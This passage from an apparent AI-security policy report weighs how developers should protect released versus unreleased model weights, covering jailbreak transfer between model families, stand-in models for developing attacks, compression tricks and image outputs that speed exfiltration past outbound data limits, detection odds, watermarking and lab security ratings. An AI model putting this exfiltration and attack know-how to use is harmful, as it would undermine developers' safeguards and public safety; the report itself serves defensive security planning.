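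An attack found this way may also work on the developer's next model. Hofer and colleagues took attacks that had worked on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and tried them on larger Qwen models, where they succeeded 22 to 36 percent of the time. The same attacks succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and at most about 8 percent of the time on one of Google's. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, also found shared weaknesses among models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

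A thief with several attacks to try can succeed even if each one has a fairly low chance of working. Suppose a thief finds ten attacks on a stolen model, and each has a 25 percent chance of working on the model's successor. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. At 2 percent each, it falls to about 18 percent. In practice, one change to the new model might block several attacks at once, which would make the thief's chance of success lower than these figures.

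The risk also depends on how the developer builds the successor. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that weaknesses in small open models tended to persist after fine-tuning. By contrast, *Snare* (2026) reports that attacks hardly carried over between a model and a version fine-tuned to resist them. A developer could therefore retrain the live model to make a thief's attacks less useful, but it would have no particular reason to do so unless it discovered the theft.

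Release increases this gain, because an unreleased model has no public service to attack. It also helps attackers who have no stolen weights, since they can practise on the service itself or on a stand-in trained to imitate it. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that jailbreaks transfer better between models that process text in similar ways. Training a stand-in on the target's harmless answers made jailbreaks developed on the stand-in work better against the target. The low success rates of jailbreaks transferred between different developers' models suggest that an ordinary open-weight model would be a poorer stand-in, unless its developer had distilled the target.

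### A starting point for further training

Stolen weights could also save a rival much of the work of building a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can fine-tune them without doing any further research. The saving can be much larger than the cost of one training run. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its V3 model covered only the computing for the final run, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The hardware can serve many projects, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that the final run may be only a small part of a developer's investment.

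A thief would also skip the stage that uses the most data. OLMo 2's initial training used 22.4 terabytes of text, while the 939,000 examples described earlier came to about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 5 gigabytes. Frontier developers do far more training than this after the initial stage, especially reinforcement learning, but a thief who stole a finished model would benefit from that too.

The saving shrinks over time because, as Ord pointed out, training an equally good model keeps getting cheaper. If algorithms keep improving at the rate given above, a rival that keeps up with the improvements could match a $200 million model for $25 million after two years, even if computing gets no cheaper.

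A company that already has a strong model might gain little from switching to a stolen one. It would have to adapt its training software to an unfamiliar design, possibly on different chips. It also could not safely publish the resulting weights, because the original developer could compare them with its own. The company might do better to keep its own model and train it to imitate the stolen one.

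A group without a strong model would save far more work by stealing one, but it could also start from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Theft would then save it only the work of closing the gap between the open-weight model and the stolen one, though that could be considerable in areas where open-weight models are weaker, such as hacking.

A fine-tuning API would not suit an intelligence agency that wants to train a model on classified documents, because the developer could see the documents. The agency could instead train an open-weight model on its own computers, and would need a stolen model only if no open-weight model was capable enough for the work.

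## Whether protection can be moved from released to unreleased models

A developer can give its unreleased models more protection without giving its released models less. It faces a trade-off only if protecting both requires the same money, staff or equipment, and if it can take these away from one model without weakening the protection of the others. Many defences protect everything a company owns, which limits how much protection it can move from one model to another.

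### Shared and per-model defences

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described ten controls that protect the weights of its more capable models. Some, including outbound limits and two-person approval, had already appeared in a report it published in May 2025. The last column of the table is an inference from what each control does.

| Control | What it does | Could it differ between models? |
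|---|---|---|
| Outbound limits | Cap how fast data can leave sensitive systems | Yes, if the models run on separate systems |
| Two-person approval | Makes a second employee approve access to weights | Yes |
| Network segmentation | Separates more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | Yes, if a model gets its own zone |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | In part |
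| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations | In part |
| Approved software only | Blocks unknown programs on staff devices | No |
| Hardware security keys | Protect staff logins against fake login pages | No |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved company devices reach systems that hold weights | No |
| Hourly re-authentication | Shortens the time for which a stolen privileged login works | No |
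| Central monitoring | Searches activity across the company for suspicious patterns | No |

Half of these controls protect people, devices and logins rather than particular models. An engineer who works on a released and an unreleased model probably uses the same laptop for both, so the company can't relax the laptop's security for only one model.

The same is true of staff vetting, checks on suppliers and the physical security of data centres. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA as foreign spies target AI companies. An employee who is good at spotting spies protects all of the company's models, both released and unreleased.

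A developer may have little security spending to move from released models to an unreleased one, because much of it may already protect both. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on security, with $70 million going to shared defences, $20 million to measures specific to its released models and $10 million to measures specific to an unreleased one. Halving the spending specific to released models would free enough money to double the spending specific to the unreleased model, but this would move only a tenth of the total budget. Taking the $10 million from shared defences instead would weaken the unreleased model's protection too.

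When a shared system fails, it can fail for several models at once. The key that contractors obtained in April 2026 worked for Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models because all were available through the same vendor platform. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another such failure, in which Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about 50,000 people had access without these filters, and the setting that turned them off also stopped the company from recording what the filters would have flagged. Neither incident exposed weights, but both came from systems that no single model's security team would have been responsible for.

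### Where the weights are exposed

RAND's five settings show how a model's exposure changes when a developer releases it.

| Setting | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Finished, though earlier versions may remain in storage | Under way or recently finished |
| Research on the trained model | May continue | Usually intensive |
| Use inside the company | Common | Varies, but can be heavy, as with Model 2 |
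| Public API | Yes, on many servers | No |
| Customers' premises | Sometimes | No |

Serving a model to the public spreads copies of its weights widely. Anthropic offered Opus 4.6, its best model in February 2026, through its own service and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Versions of Claude for national security work run on two other Amazon clouds, which handle secret and top-secret material.

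In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) compare the risks of training and serving. During training, the weights keep changing and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. Once the model is in service, identical copies stay in the memory of many rented machines for long periods. The developer controls the software on those machines, but the cloud company owns the hardware, and other customers may share parts of it. Someone with access to that hardware might be able to read the weights without breaking into the developer's software.

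Confidential computing reduces this risk. It uses protections built into the chips to encrypt data travelling between them and to stop unauthorised programs from reading their memory. The weights still sit unencrypted in that memory, so the protection is incomplete. Jain and colleagues report that it adds a delay of about 10 to 20 percent and that most models run without it. Their alternative scrambles the layout of the weights in memory, which makes the weights hard to reassemble from a stolen copy. Llama and Qwen models ran at close to normal speed with this method, but it does not protect against a thief who takes over the serving computer.

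Cost is the best practical argument for starting such measures with unreleased models. Suppose a developer serves its public models on 100,000 chips and runs an unreleased model on 5,000, all at the rental price of $3.67 per chip-hour used earlier. If confidential computing required 15 percent more chips, protecting the public models would cost about $480 million a year, and protecting the unreleased one about $24 million. A delay does not translate exactly into extra chips, but the ratio would hold. The developer could afford to protect the unreleased model long before the public ones, without taking any protection away from them.

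Unreleased models are vulnerable in a different way because more people work closely on them. Researchers change the code around the model, test new versions and move files between clusters. Anthropic's current weight security standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition presumably includes many of the researchers who work on a new model, so the standard gives the least assurance against the people closest to unreleased weights.

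Having fewer copies does not necessarily make a model safer overall. In an invented example, each site that holds the weights has a 1 percent chance of a theft in a year, and each person with direct access has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one.

| | Sites | People with direct access | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20 | 20 | 1 − 0.99²⁰ × 0.999²⁰ ≈ 19.8% |
| Unreleased model | 2 | 200 | 1 − 0.99² × 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 19.8% |

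The two risks are equal, but the developer would have to reduce them in different ways. Securing the machines or using fewer sites would do the most to protect the released model, whereas for the unreleased one the developer should reduce how many people can access the weights. Spending on server hardware would do little about the main risk to the unreleased model, and giving fewer researchers access would be more inconvenient than expensive.

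### Outbound limits

A developer can set a different limit on outgoing data for each model. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte takes about 11.6 days, so copying the two-terabyte model used as an example throughout this report would take about 23 days. The limit gives the developer time to notice a theft but doesn't stop it.

A released model has to send answers to its customers, so the limit can't be lower than the rate those answers require. The 25-chip system described earlier, handling 100 requests at once, produces 4,500 tokens a second, or roughly 20 kilobytes of text. If the developer set the limit at that rate, copying two terabytes would take more than three years, and customers would get no answers in the meantime. But a popular service might run a thousand such systems. A single limit shared by all of them would have to allow 20 megabytes a second, enough to copy the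 model in about 28 hours. Limits therefore work much better on each group of servers than on the service as a whole.

An unreleased model has no public customers, so its servers could have a tighter limit. But researchers may need to copy entire versions of it between clusters. The developer would have to allow these transfers within a protected network and apply the tighter limit at the network's edge.

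Compression can remove much of the delay. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller if willing to repair the damage with some further training. For a one-terabyte file, the waiting time would change as follows:

| Outbound limit | Uncompressed | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
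| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 7.2 days | 1.2 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 72 days | 11.6 days |

The evidence for such strong compression comes from small models. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5 percent on a test of general knowledge before compression, and 54.9 percent after researchers compressed it by a reported factor of roughly 16 and retrained it on a billion tokens. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed by a factor of about 11, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent on a test where guessing scores about 25 percent. It was retrained on only 50 million tokens, which may explain part of the drop.

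Brown and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink by a factor of 160. They based this estimate on how closely the reconstructed weights matched the originals and did not test what the compressed model could do. The ratios also assume that each weight starts at 16 bits. If the developer already stores its model at four bits per weight, as some do to save memory, compressing it to the same final size would shrink the file only by a factor of about four.

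The study includes a simple model of a theft from a public service that runs a GPT-4-sized language model with 1.8 trillion weights, assuming a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. The table is based on the study's upper estimates of how much data a thief could send out unnoticed.

| What customers receive | Compression | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 6,000 | 0.2% |
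| Text | 32 times | 188 | 83% |
| Text and images | None | 118 | 89% |
| Text and images | 32 times | 3.7 | 99.6% |

Adding images helps the thief even more than compressing the model does, because the service then sends each customer about 50 times as much data. A company that adds images, voice or video to a released model therefore makes its limits on outbound data less useful, unless it produces that media on separate machines from the ones holding the main model's weights. The detection rate is a guess, and the study does not account for a thief becoming easier to notice when sending more data. Compressing the model 32-fold would also damage it. At slightly less compression, the 1.5-billion-weight model lost about eight points on the knowledge test.

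The researchers also tried to make weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together. This was unreliable because they found a way to undo much of the rearrangement.

A forensic watermark gave better results. This is a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer made a particular copy. Adding one took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and the researchers could still read it without errors after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. Watermarking takes so little computation that a developer has no reason to choose between watermarking released and unreleased models. A recovered mark could show whether a stolen copy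 came from a partner's cloud or a research cluster, so the company would know where to spend more.

### How well OpenAI and Anthropic protect weights now

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level at which a developer can probably stop criminal syndicates, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3.

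Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders could miss both defences and weaknesses. But it hardly weakens the broader conclusion, because Anthropic had already said in August that it could not stop the most capable states.

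*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives few details about how well the ten controls work. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but removed those caveats from the public version without indicating which six. The company expects protection to become harder as it adds computing power from more providers, some with less mature security than others. Much of that added computing power presumably serves customers, so the released models may be becoming more exposed even as Anthropic develops more valuable internal ones.

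If the reported ratings are about right, moving security effort from released to unreleased models would make little difference against a top-tier intelligence service. A state that can defeat a company's shared defences could probably reach both kinds of model. To keep it out, the company would have to improve those defences or build a separate, much stronger environment for a few models.

Much of this may need public money. *AI Security Priorities* ranks the most important work in AI security, based on interviews and a workshop. It places confidential computing fourth, partnerships between government and companies sixth, and tamper-resistant hardware modules for storing weights eighth. It also recommends public investment in protections that individual companies can't justify commercially. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and could profit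 from parts of the agenda. But the case for public money doesn't depend on their judgment, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company that built it.

### What developers' policies tie security to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. Three of its four thresholds concern people who might misuse a model. For each of the three, a developer should be able to argue that these people would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

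| What the model can do | Whom the developer should guard against | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced groups | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI | All users, including those backed by top-tier states, and malicious insiders | Roughly SL4 |

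None of these recommendations weakens when a company releases the model. They are meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It promises protections at least as strong as its current ones for the two weapons thresholds. For automated research, it promises ambitious projects to find better defences against the world's best-resourced attackers.

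Anthropic also bases protection on a model's capability rather than its age. It calls its baseline protections AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2, and its stronger ones ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 are both sold to the public, but Opus 4 gets ASL-3 while Haiku 4.5 gets only ASL-2 because it is less capable.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind took a similar approach in the 2025 versions of their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" abilities, and also during development for models with "Critical" abilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched thresholds for dangerous abilities with recommended levels of security.

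A note in Anthropic's policy gives some support to the view that weight theft matters less after release. In May 2025, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. It explained that its main concern about weapons at that level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. This reasoning made sense when testers could find universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but it has become less convincing as safeguards have improved.

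### Three rules for dividing protection

A developer could protect all its models equally, protect them according to their abilities, or reduce their protection over time after release. The table applies these rules to four Anthropic models. Its version of the third rule, which relaxes protection six months after public release, is invented.

| Model | Equal protection | By ability | By time since release |
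|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Strong | Baseline | Relaxed since April 2026 |
| Fable 5 | Strong | Strong | Relaxed from 9 December 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | Strong | Strong | Strong indefinitely |
| Model 2 | Strong | Strong | Strong indefinitely |

**Equal protection** works even if the developer misjudges a model. An internal version that nobody has finished testing gets the same defences as every other model, so it is already protected if a dangerous ability is discovered later. But equal protection is more expensive. In the earlier example, confidential computing would cost about $504 million a year for all the models together, compared with $24 million for the unreleased one alone. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) ("Concern in the US") also warns that stronger security could cost the companies heavily.

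If a company gave released and unreleased models the same protection but wouldn't pay for the strictest security for all of them, it would have to choose a standard it could afford across its whole public service. Its most valuable internal model would then get less protection than it could have had. Strict approvals for small, harmless models could also lead staff to approve requests without reading them.

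Protecting models according to their ability puts expensive measures where a theft would do the most harm, but it can leave a dangerous model poorly protected until the developer has tested it. Developers could avoid this by starting every new large model at the strictest level and relaxing protection only after the tests.

The rule also depends on which abilities the company counts. None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns hacking, although Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking skills. Anthropic's strongest models still get ASL-3 protection because they have crossed one of the four, but a model that was excellent at hacking and poor at biology might not get it. OpenAI's rating system does cover hacking.

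Broad categories are another problem. ASL-3 covers models from Opus 4 upwards, even though Mythos 5 is far more capable than Opus 4. A developer could add levels within that range, but this would complicate its systems and create more chances to put a model in the wrong level.

**Protection by time since release** is the simplest rule to apply, because everyone knows the release date and nobody has to run a test. It would also save the most on old models. But the release date is a poor guide to how much a theft would still add. By the stricter measure, open-weight models took 286 days to match o3, so a six-month rule would have relaxed o3's protection more than three months too early. Mythos Preview never had a public release, so it would have kept full protection even after GLM-5.3 came close to it in hacking.

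In December the rule would expose Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, since the two share weights. It would also let attackers time their attempts. A state that failed to steal a model in its fifth month on sale could wait a few weeks and try again against weaker defences.

A developer could avoid most of these failures by relaxing protection only after comparing the model with the best open-weight alternative in each dangerous field, such as hacking and biology. It would have to remove both models' safeguards before comparing them, and repeat the comparison for every other model that shares the same weights. This would be a version of protection by ability that accounts for what thieves can get elsewhere. It would need careful oversight, because a company trying to save money would have a reason to find the open-weight model good enough. Anthropic's policy offers a precedent by requiring its board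 and a separate trust to approve the risk report if the company decides to go ahead with a model largely because other developers' models already pose similar risks.

Even for a model that passes this comparison, a developer can often save money without weakening any defence. It could withdraw the model from partners' clouds, serve the remaining customers from one or two well-protected sites and delete unneeded copies. In the earlier example, reducing the released model's sites from 20 to two would cut its yearly risk of theft from about 20 percent to 4 percent and leave the company with fewer machines to secure.
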